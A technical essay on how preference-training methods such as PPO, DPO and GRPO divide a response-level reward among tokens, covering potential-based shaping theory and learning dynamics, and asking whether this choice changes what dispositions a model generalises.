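# Reward granularity in preference training: does it change which dispositions a model learns?

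## How one preference judgment becomes thousands of small updates

In preference training, usually one of the last stages of making a language model, developers adjust the model toward responses that people like. A person, or another model used in place of one, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes responses like the chosen one more likely relative to responses like the rejected one. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, list ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Claude among the models trained this way.

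The judgment covers a whole response, but the model writes the response one small piece at a time, and training has to adjust the probability of each piece separately. Some rule must therefore divide the reward or penalty among the parts of the response. A part's credit is the share it receives. Granularity is the size of the parts that get separate credit, which can be the whole response, a sentence, a reasoning step, a marked phrase, or a single word. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, put credit assignment first on a list of things to improve, asking whether training could credit smaller parts, given that people judge whole responses. By July 2026, Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, had counted 56 methods for assigning credit within a language model's output, nearly all of them for reasoning problems or for agents that act over many turns. It is much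 less clear whether the choice of method changes what a model carries over to new situations, such as whether it learns a manner of writing or the ability to be right, and whether it learns sound reasoning or only right answers.

### Tokens, policies and pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the policy $\pi$ assigns the token at position $t$ the probability $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the response before that token. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log probability is a sum with one term per token.

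These sums have many terms. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed votes from Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. The average response was about 800 tokens long, so a single vote applies to about 1,600 tokens on average. According to Zhang, solutions to hard competition mathematics problems take 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more.

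Suppose a prompt asks what a jacket cost originally if it costs £80 after a 20% discount. Answer A is "Happy to help! The £80 is what remains after the discount, so it is 80% of the original price. Dividing 80 by 0.8 gives £100. To check: 20% of 100 is 20, and 100 minus 20 is 80." Answer B is "Add the 20% back on: £96." A judge prefers A. This is a preference judgment, a statement that one response to a prompt is better than another.

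### From a choice to a number

To train on such choices, developers need a model of how they come about. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

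The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. The formula uses one reward for each whole response and has no separate rewards for tokens.

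Two standard routes lead from here to a trained policy. They part company over whether to write the reward down as a separate model.

### Reward model, then reinforcement learning

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model: a network that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Its training loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,A) - r(x,B))$, which falls as the model scores the winner further above the loser. The policy then writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

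$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little.

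At this point each response still has a single score, and the update divides it among the tokens. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write the update of every common method in one form. For each token, the method takes the direction in parameter space that would make that token more probable given the text before it, multiplies it by a coefficient, and adds up the results. A positive coefficient raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the coefficient's size determines how strong the push is. How much credit each token gets depends largely on this coefficient.

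In the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the coefficient is produced in two steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the first step, in which the reward model scores the finished response, the episode ends, and a KL penalty applies at each token. In the formula Ivison and colleagues give, each token gets its own small reward of $-\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the last token also gets the reward model's score. With this step alone, the reward model's entire score for the jacket answer would be assigned to its final full stop.

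A second network, the value model, spreads the reward across the tokens. It takes an unfinished response and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage is the difference between how well things went and how well the value model predicted they would go. It serves as the token's coefficient, apart from a cap on the size of each update. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a token's advantage is the rise in the prediction across that token, plus a discounted share of the rises after it. In Ivison and colleagues' settings, the discount is 0.95 per token, so a rise 60 tokens later counts for about 5% of its size. Suppose that answer A will score 2, and that the prediction rises from 0.5 after "Happy to help!" to 1.8 after "80% of the original price". The words that set the problem up correctly together receive most of that 1.3-point rise.

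PPO thus gives different tokens different credit even though the judge supplied one verdict. Whether the right tokens get credit depends on the value model. This is a weakness because the value model receives a true score only at the end of each response, so it has little information for its predictions partway through. Zhang calls the quality of these predictions a matter of debate.

### Direct preference optimization

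Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with both the separate reward model and the value model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known fact about the RLHF objective: for any reward, the best policy is the starting model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. They turned the equation round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

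The awkward term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two probabilities, is the implicit reward. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

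Developers can minimize this directly on stored pairs, without having the model write anything new.

The coefficient on each token of A is $\beta$ times the probability, under the current implicit rewards, of the wrong outcome, B beating A. The coefficient on each token of B is the negative of that. At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so the coefficients are $+\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$, and they shrink as the model comes to favour A. Every token in a response gets the same coefficient (uniform credit), so "Happy" gets exactly as much as "0.8".

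An equal push on every token need not change every token equally, though. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, and so is the implicit reward, so one can calculate each token's share after training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, did this with a small model trained by DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and planted two errors, a salary of 250k in place of 38k and a "management position" in place of an entry-level one. The implicit reward changed at the planted errors and stayed much the same on the other words. The paper presents this as a qualitative sign that calls for larger studies. The result concerns how the model scores text it is given, which is quite different from how it writes.

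### GRPO: one advantage for every token

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the fresh responses of PPO and drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives two reasons: the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train one that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead has the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and compares them with one another. The advantage of response $i$ is

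$$\hat{A}_{i} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the response gets that number. If four answers to the jacket question score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. All the tokens of the best answer share the 1.41, greeting included. Zhang calls this "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

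Most of the recent evidence on granularity comes from GRPO, and much of it involves no preference judgments. DeepSeek-R1, the best-known model trained with GRPO, learned to reason from rewards based on rules that check the final answer and its format. GRPO turns one number into updates on many tokens in the same way whether the number comes from rules or from preferences. But a rule-based reward depends only on what the rules check, while a human's judgment can depend on anything in the response.

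### What the judgment leaves out

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B. Unlike B, A is correct, and it is also longer, more polite and better reasoned. The judge may have cared about one of these differences or all four, but the judgment doesn't record which. A method that assigns credit uniformly reinforces the tokens behind all four equally.

Real preference data have the same problem, though its extent varies by dataset. Fradkin and colleagues fitted a model of choice to 115,396 Arena votes and found that users value accuracy most, but style also mattered, and users differed in how much they liked length and tables. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want with what they reward. It found that response length had the strongest link to ratings, though the survey had not asked about it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning answers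 to clinical questions were systematically longer, while preference ran against the qualities that matter for safety. By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length had only a modest effect and that politeness markers were almost equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

None of these associations shows that judges reward length itself, since a longer answer often contains more. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of cases. The researchers then reversed the lengths and collected 300 new judgments from 12 annotators, but their analysis still could not separate a bias toward length from the effect of substantive quality.

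More data of the same kind would not settle it either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that many reward functions fit the same set of preferences, however large the set is, and that a feature unrelated to quality can be indistinguishable from one that is related. For example, "prefer correct answers" and "prefer long answers" both pick A over B, and would lead to different choices only on other prompts.

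For that reason, we define what a model has learned by its behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. A disposition is a tendency that shows up across such prompts, and the term implies nothing about intentions. Finding out which disposition a model took from pairs like the jacket pair requires prompts where the four differences don't occur together. A request for only a number separates correctness from length, because a model that has learned to write more will pad its answer. A request to skip the pleasantries does the same for politeness. Problems where a faulty method happens to reach the right answer separate correctness from sound reasoning. The trained model's behaviour also has to be compared with the starting model's, since the starting model may already have had the tendency.

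A test of whether a bias has been removed also has to use text that the trained model writes itself. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO against a preference-based reward model and added a length penalty. Responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. The model answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while its multiple-choice score did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish removing a bias from shifting it elsewhere.

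### Three meanings of "finer credit"

The phrase covers three different interventions, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

Researchers can redistribute the same score across an answer's tokens. The jacket answer keeps its total of 2, but most of it goes to the tokens around "dividing 80 by 0.8" and little to the greeting. The judge gives no new information, so the new split reflects an algorithm's estimate of what mattered. PPO's value model already does this. Under certain conditions, redistributing the score doesn't change which policy is best.

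More detailed judgments add new information. A judge might underline the division step, or score each line of the working. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant in which a reward model scores every reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it. This changes both the information in the training signal and how credit is distributed across tokens, so a gain could come from either. More detailed ratings can also improve the overall judgment of a response without showing which parts deserve credit. Ivison and colleagues trained models by DPO on 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with model-written ratings, and compared a single overall rating with the average of separate ratings for separate qualities. Every token in a response got the same credit in both cases, but the averaged ratings gave a slightly better model, scoring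 61.0 against 60.3 across their benchmarks.

The third intervention changes how the loss is averaged. The original GRPO loss divides each response's sum by that response's length, so an advantage of 1.41 gives each token a weight of 0.024 in a 60-token answer and 0.0024 in a 600-token one. This tenfold difference comes from length alone, not from any judgment about the tokens. Wang and colleagues list two alternatives in use, which are to divide by the total number of tokens in the group or not to divide by length at all. The DPO loss does not divide by length, so a long response contributes more terms.

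## When dividing the reward differently should change nothing

Splitting a fixed score among the tokens of an answer adds no information about which answers are good, so one might expect it not to change what a model learns. A 1999 theorem gives precise conditions under which this holds, but language model training only partly meets them.

The theorem addresses an old problem with agents that learn by trial and error. An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before reaching it, so designers add small rewards along the way as hints, but these can backfire. Klassen's slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for riding toward a goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen reduces the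 problem to a row of positions where each ordinary move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal makes the reward 2 for a step forward and −1 for a step back. The agent then has no reason to finish, because it can move back and forth forever and gain 1 on each round trip.

The problem still appears in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), where a language model wrote extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds. On a grid with lava to avoid, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without extra rewards and 38.2% with rewards written in a single attempt, though results varied widely between runs. The paper notes that a bonus given at every step can favour longer runs. In text, the equivalent would be a small bonus for every polite phrase, added to the response's score.

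### The theorem and its condition on endings

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of hint that is safe. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add the change in potential to its reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

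The discount $\gamma$ multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. This method is called potential-based shaping. If the bicycle's positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discount ($\gamma = 1$), a step forward still nets 2, but a step back now loses 4 because it also gives back the 3 gained by stepping forward. A round trip loses 2, as it did without the hints.

The theorem holds for any choice of $\Phi$: every policy that is optimal with the added reward is optimal without it, and the reverse. To see why, let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Shaping changes this to

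$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The shift is the same for every action available in $s$, so the actions keep their order. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes updated in 2025, proves the identity for every policy, not only the best one. Shaping therefore changes neither each action's advantage nor how far a policy falls short of the best one. The notes trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: under an assumption about which states can follow which, no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policies.

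Over a whole run of $N$ steps, the added rewards collapse. Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends survive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is harmless because the agent hasn't done anything yet, but the final potential can change which outcome the agent prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, one with no reward and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for the unrewarded ending and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the rewarded one, so the agent prefers the unrewarded ending for any discount above about 0.10. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, so that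 the last step subtracts whatever potential the agent had built up.

This condition always applies to language models, because each finished response is a different ending. Suppose a developer used the reward model's score for the text so far as the potential and forgot to set it to zero for finished responses. Without discounting, training would count the score twice, once as the reward and once as the final potential. Doubling the reward without changing the KL penalty is equivalent to halving $\beta$, so the best policy would move further from the starting model.

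The theorem still holds with a KL penalty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that shaping also preserves the best policy when the objective includes a bonus for randomness. The usual RLHF objective has this form if we count $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as part of each token's reward.

### Credit already paid is a baseline

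In text, a large class of splits is potential-based shaping. Suppose each token $t$ receives a reward $\tilde r_t$ that depends only on the prompt and the text up to and including that token, and these rewards add up to the response's score $R$. Let $C_t = \tilde r_1 + \dots + \tilde r_t$ be the total reward given through token $t$. Let the potential be $C_t$ for the unfinished text after token $t$, and zero for a finished response. If we start with a scheme that gives all of $R$ on the last token and add the changes in this potential, we get exactly the rewards $\tilde r_t$. Each earlier token gains its own reward, and the last token gets $R$ minus the rewards already given.

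*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a split of this type from an ordinary reward model. The model scores the unfinished response after every token, and each token's reward is the change in score it caused. In their illustration, a response about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse scores 0.8 overall, and the opening "Yes" gets the largest share. The shares add up to the response's score minus the score of the bare prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt. Li and colleagues justify the method with the shaping theorem and a result from Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), who introduced the reward redistribution method RUDDER. That result shows that two tasks have the same optimal policies if they differ only in how they spread the reward over time and have the same expected total. Li and colleagues treat their token rewards as a departure from the standard setting,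 because each reward depends on the previous state as well as the current one. For text this hardly matters, since the current state contains all the earlier ones.

These results concern the policy at the end of training. For the simplest training method, the policy gradient, one can show something stronger, namely that each expected update stays the same. Each token's coefficient is all the reward from that token onward:

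$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big(\tilde r_t + \tilde r_{t+1} + \dots + \tilde r_T\big)\Big]$$

The bracket equals $R - C_{t-1}$, the whole score less the credit already paid. But $C_{t-1}$ was settled before the model chose token $t$, so it multiplies every possible choice equally, and its average contribution is

$$C_{t-1}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t}) = C_{t-1}\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t}) = C_{t-1}\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

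Researchers call a quantity that they subtract in this way a baseline. It changes individual updates and leaves their average alone.

Take a four-token response that scores 1, and split the score as 0.1, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5.

| Token | Own reward | Credit already paid | Coefficient if the last token gets the whole score | Coefficient with the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
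| 3 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

On this one response, splitting the reward gives the third token less than a third of the push it would otherwise have had, but the difference disappears on average. Suppose that at the third position the model picks this token 80% of the time and some other token 20% of the time. Drawing this token moves its logit (the raw score from which the model computes its probability) in proportion to +0.2, and drawing the other token moves that same logit in proportion to −0.8. Subtracting 0.7 from the coefficient in both cases changes the average push by $-0.7 \times (0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8)$, which is zero.

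The calculation depends on crediting each token with all the reward that comes after it. A method that used only each token's own reward would push the third token down by 0.2, even if the fourth token's reward of 0.5 depended on it.

It also concerns averages, while real training uses a limited number of sampled responses. Two splits with the same average can differ greatly in how noisy their updates are. Klassen notes that if the potential equalled the best achievable future reward, the remaining value would be zero in every state, "which would make learning easy". A good split can therefore speed up training. PPO's value model is already meant to do this. If its predictions are exact, switching to the split lowers them by $C_{t-1}$ and leaves the advantages identical for every response, not only on average. So a split should help PPO most where the value model is inaccurate.

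### Weights, and splits made in hindsight

Baseline arguments don't cover many of the methods called token-level credit. These methods multiply the response's advantage by a weight for each token, say 2 for an important token and 0.5 for a minor one.

If the weight depends only on the text before the token, any positive weights would lead to the same best policy, provided the policy could set its probabilities separately for every possible text. Training would push it toward the same choices after each text, and the weights would affect only how quickly. A real network uses the same parameters for every text, so improving its choices after one text can worsen them after another, and the weights affect where training settles. For example, suppose a single parameter $\theta$ affects both the greeting and the working of an answer. The greeting is best at $\theta = 1$ and the working at $\theta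 = -1$, and the score falls with the square of the distance from each. With equal weights, training settles at 0. If the greeting counts three times as much, it settles at 0.5.

Weights that depend on the chosen token can make training favour one token over another that scores equally well. Suppose the model opens its answer with "Sure" or "80", each half the time, and every response in the batch has an advantage of 1 whichever word it opens with. With equal weights, the updates towards the two words cancel on average. With a weight of 1 for "80" and 0.2 for "Sure", the logit for "80" gets an average push of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. On prompts where the responses have negative advantages, the push lowers the logit for "80" instead. This happens because the token weights multiply an advantage that belongs to the whole response. An accurate advantage for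 each token would be zero for both words, so the weights would have no effect.

A split can also have the right total and still train the wrong behavior, if it depends on how the response turned out. Consider a two-token answer whose first token never varies. The second token is right half the time, for a score of 1, and wrong half the time, for a score of 0. Suppose someone divides the credit after reading each finished answer. In right answers the first token gets 1 and the second gets 0; in wrong answers the first gets −0.5 and the second gets 0.5. The totals are correct, but the second token's coefficient is 0 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, so training makes the wrong token more likely.

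The derivation fails here because the credit given to the first token depends on the second. That credit is not yet fixed when the model chooses the second token, so subtracting it biases the update. The expected total is unchanged, and so are the policies that maximize it, but the updates no longer lead toward those policies. Attention-based and Shapley splits can have this problem when they are computed from the finished response. Crediting every token with the full total would remove the bias, but the reward would no longer be divided among the tokens.

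Hindsight can also enter through the value model. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict, at each token, how much of a response is still to come. They average its errors over all the tokens in a batch. Averaging within each response first would weight each token by one over the response's final length, which is unknown when the model writes the token, and would change the quantity the network learns to predict. The same would happen to a value model in preference training. Suppose half the continuations of some opening produce a 100-token response that scores 1, and half produce a 300-token response that scores 0. The correct prediction is 0.5, but with errors weighted by one over length, the network learns to predict 0.75.

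### Reading DPO token by token

DPO has no token rewards to split, since it starts from a formula for whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues asked in *From r to Q* what happens if one starts from tokens instead. They suppose that each token has some true reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, unknown to the developer, and that judges compare the sums. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best total reward, net of the KL penalty, that a policy can expect from state $s$ onward. For the best policy $\pi^*$, they then show that

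$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the true token reward plus a change in potential, with $V^*$ as the potential. When these terms are summed over a response, the potentials cancel except for $V^*$ at the prompt. That value is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when they are compared, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. The training procedure is therefore the same whether the derivation treats the response as a single action or as a series of choices.

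The formula also shows that a token's implicit reward is an advantage, meaning how much the token changed the expected outcome, given the best possible continuation. If judges care only about the finished response, $r$ is zero for every token except the last, but a token in the middle still gets a large positive or negative implicit reward when it makes a good ending more or less likely. This fits the job-offer summary with planted errors, where the implicit reward changed at the false salary and not at the end of the text. But the derivation assumes that training has found the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues say that how close a real model's token scores come to the true advantages depends on the training data.

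Implicit rewards are informative only when compared with each other, so the sign of one does not show whether a token was good. The implicit reward at any state, averaged over tokens drawn from the reference model, equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so this average is negative wherever training has changed the model's token probabilities. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, and the implicit rewards of those responses then tend to fall during DPO training, even as their lead over the rejected ones grows.

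Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the token scores are useful by searching for summaries with a high total score. At each step, the model kept several partial summaries and extended the most probable ones. On 256 test prompts, keeping five raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Beyond five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate dropped. The totals therefore track quality, but only when the search is limited.

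### Why votes cannot reveal the right split

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent the preferences produced by any token rewards, but this does not show that DPO recovers the token rewards behind the judges' choices. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons of complete runs, made by judges who choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, determine the rewards only up to potential-based shaping. In the four-token example, rewards of 0.1, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5 lead to the same predicted votes as four equal rewards of 0.25, or a single reward of 1 at the end, so collecting more votes would not distinguish them. Exact numerical scores for whole responses would resolve only a constant and leave the rest of the ambiguity.

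Comparisons of fragments are much more informative. Skalse and colleagues prove that if judges could compare any two stretches of a run, including a single step against nothing, their choices would determine the reward of every step that can occur. This is a reason to expect feedback on parts of a response to add information that redistributing an overall score cannot. But the result assumes unlimited comparisons and judges whose errors follow the formula exactly, conditions that no annotation project comes close to meeting.

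The ambiguity does no harm when the rewards are used to find the best policy on the same task, because all the candidate rewards have the same best policy. It matters when someone reads token scores as an explanation, for example as evidence that judges disliked a particular phrase. It also matters for the methods described above that multiply by weights or use each token's reward alone, because equivalent splits then lead to different updates.

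### Where real training departs from the theory

Discounting breaks neutrality most directly. The theorem requires the factor $\gamma$ in front of $\Phi(s')$, and a split that only adds up to the score doesn't have it. With a discount of 0.95 per token, the four-token response is worth 0.86 at its start if the last token gets the whole score and 0.92 if the score is split. Two responses with equal scores can then differ in value because one receives its reward earlier. Rafailov and colleagues note that RLHF typically doesn't discount rewards, so this problem is avoidable.

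The discount inside PPO's advantage works differently, because it applies to later changes in the value model's predictions. It is harmless when those predictions are exact, but not when they are poor. Suppose that an untrained value model predicts zero everywhere. If the last token gets the whole score, a token far from the end receives almost none of it. If the score is split across tokens, that same token receives its own reward in full, so the split determines which tokens get a meaningful learning signal early in training. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a related result for agents that learn the value of each action: potential-based shaping produces the same updates throughout learning as starting from different initial estimates.

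A baseline is neutral because its effects on different samples add up to zero. With PPO's clipping, which caps each update, they may no longer do so, because the cap can trim some samples and not others. It acts on each sample separately and depends on the sign of the coefficient, which a baseline can reverse. For example, if earlier tokens have already received 0.7 of reward in a response that scores only 0.5, the next token's coefficient goes from 0.5 to −0.2.

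The potential can change during training without changing which policies are optimal, according to an earlier proof that Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They train simulated robots with a potential learned from a small vision model's judgments of images, and update it as they go. After each update, they recompute the stored rewards so that old and new potentials don't mix. They argue that inaccurate judgments can reduce the gain in learning speed but cannot make the final policy worse. Even so, they keep the potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1. A potential of 5 just before the goal would turn the final reward into −4. The theory permits this, but a learning algorithm may handle it badly. A changing potential also makes it harder to train a value model alongside it, because the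 correct predictions keep changing.

A guarantee about optimal policies matters little if training ends well before reaching one. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) studied agents in three rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with extra rewards for actions that matched written instructions. In theory, the extra rewards preserved the optimal policy. In practice, agents also received them for behaviour that only partly matched an instruction, and learned more slowly with them than without them, provided the comparison agents explored well. The extra rewards did help agents trained with plain PPO, which struggled in all three rooms without them.

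Li and colleagues found a departure from the theory in preference training itself. Their split preserves the optimal policies in theory, but it led to higher reward scores than ordinary PPO on a question-answering dataset with three different base models. An attention-based split did worse than ordinary PPO. If ordinary PPO and Li and colleagues' split had both reached an optimal policy, they would have scored the same, so the gap between them must come from the path of training and where it ended, or from one of the other departures. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

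### Equally good policies can behave differently elsewhere

Even without these departures, the theorem compares policies only by their reward on the training task, and several policies often tie. Huang and colleagues restate a simple version of this point: a reward given only for reaching a goal separates policies that succeed from those that fail, but cannot rank the ones that succeed. Similarly, a checker that looks only at final answers cannot distinguish correct answers reached by sound reasoning from those reached by faulty reasoning. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it doesn't determine which of them training will find.

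In theory, the KL penalty removes such ties by leaving a single best policy, but only for prompts that occur in training. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons leave the reward completely undetermined in situations that the training task never reaches. They add that if a model then has to act in very different situations, its behavior will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies.

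Two models could both respond to every training prompt in the manner of answer A about the jacket and still have different dispositions. When a user asks for only a number, one gives just the number, and the other still adds the greeting and the working. Both models earned the same reward in training, so both count as optimal under every split that the theorem covers. But changing how training divides the credit could favour one over the other by altering which parameters move first and how far.

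## Why equal credit does not produce equal learning

Under uniform credit, every token in a response gets the same coefficient. But how much the model learns from a token also depends on how probable the token already was and on what else the same parameters control. Both factors affect which parts of a rewarded answer become general habits.

### Tokens the model already expected

For each possible next token $k$, the network computes a logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the response contains the token $y$, its log probability is

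$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A small increase in $z_y$ raises the first term by the same amount and the second by $p_y$ times that amount, so the log probability rises at a rate of $1 - p_y$. An increase in any other logit $z_k$ affects only the second term, and the log probability falls at a rate of $p_k$. Multiplying by the advantage gives the push on all the logits at once:

$$\hat{A}\,(e_y - p)$$

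Here $p$ is the list of current probabilities, and $e_y$ is a list with 1 for token $y$ and 0 for every other token. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats the gap between the target $e_y$ and the prediction $p$ as a force that weakens as the prediction approaches the target.

Suppose that in answer A about the jacket, the model gives "help" a probability of 0.99 after "Happy to", and gives "0.8" a probability of 0.3 after "Dividing 80 by". Both tokens have an advantage of 1. The gradient is 0.01 for the logit of "help" and 0.7 for the logit of "0.8", which is 70 times as large. The changes in probability differ even more. If each position has only two candidates and the step size is 0.1, "0.8" goes from 30% to about 33%, while "help" goes from 99% to about 99.002%.

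In this case uniform credit teaches the model more about the division than about the end of the greeting. The model is uncertain about the greeting mainly at the first word, where it could have started differently. If "Happy" also had a probability of 0.3, it would get as large a push as "0.8".

In PPO and GRPO, the model is trained on its own responses, so it mostly samples tokens to which it gives high probability. Averaged over those samples, the squared length of $e_y - p$ is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is the chance that two independent draws at that position would differ. The average is about 0.02 where one token has 99% probability and another has 1%, and 0.5 where two tokens are equally likely. For advantages of a given size, the gradient on the logits is therefore largest, on average, where the model could easily have written a different token.

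DPO trains on stored responses, so a rejected response may contain tokens the model would hardly ever write. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and the rejected response contains the last one. With an advantage of −1, that token's logit falls by 0.99, and each of the others rises by its own probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.69, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.002. The most likely token gains nine percentage points, while the two middle tokens lose probability even though neither was penalized. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on stored responses can make even the desired responses less likely.

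### How an update reaches other contexts

So far the calculation has treated logits as if training could adjust them directly. Training actually changes the parameters, which the model uses in every context. Let $J_u$ be the matrix that describes how each logit in context $u$ responds to each parameter. With a step size of $\eta$, an update on token $y$ in that context changes the parameters by $\eta J_u^{\top} \hat{A}(e_y - p_u)$. In some other context $o$, the logits then change by approximately

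$$\Delta z_o \approx \eta\, K_{o,u}\, \hat{A}\,(e_y - p_u), \qquad K_{o,u} = J_o J_u^{\top}$$

The matrix $K_{o,u}$, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much the logits in both contexts depend on the same parameters. If it is zero, training in $u$ does not change the logits in $o$, but if it is large, much of the training's effect on the logits in $u$ carries over to $o$, even though the model received no reward there. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it holds for small steps. In a language model, the context includes the response so far, and the effects of all the tokens in a training response add up.

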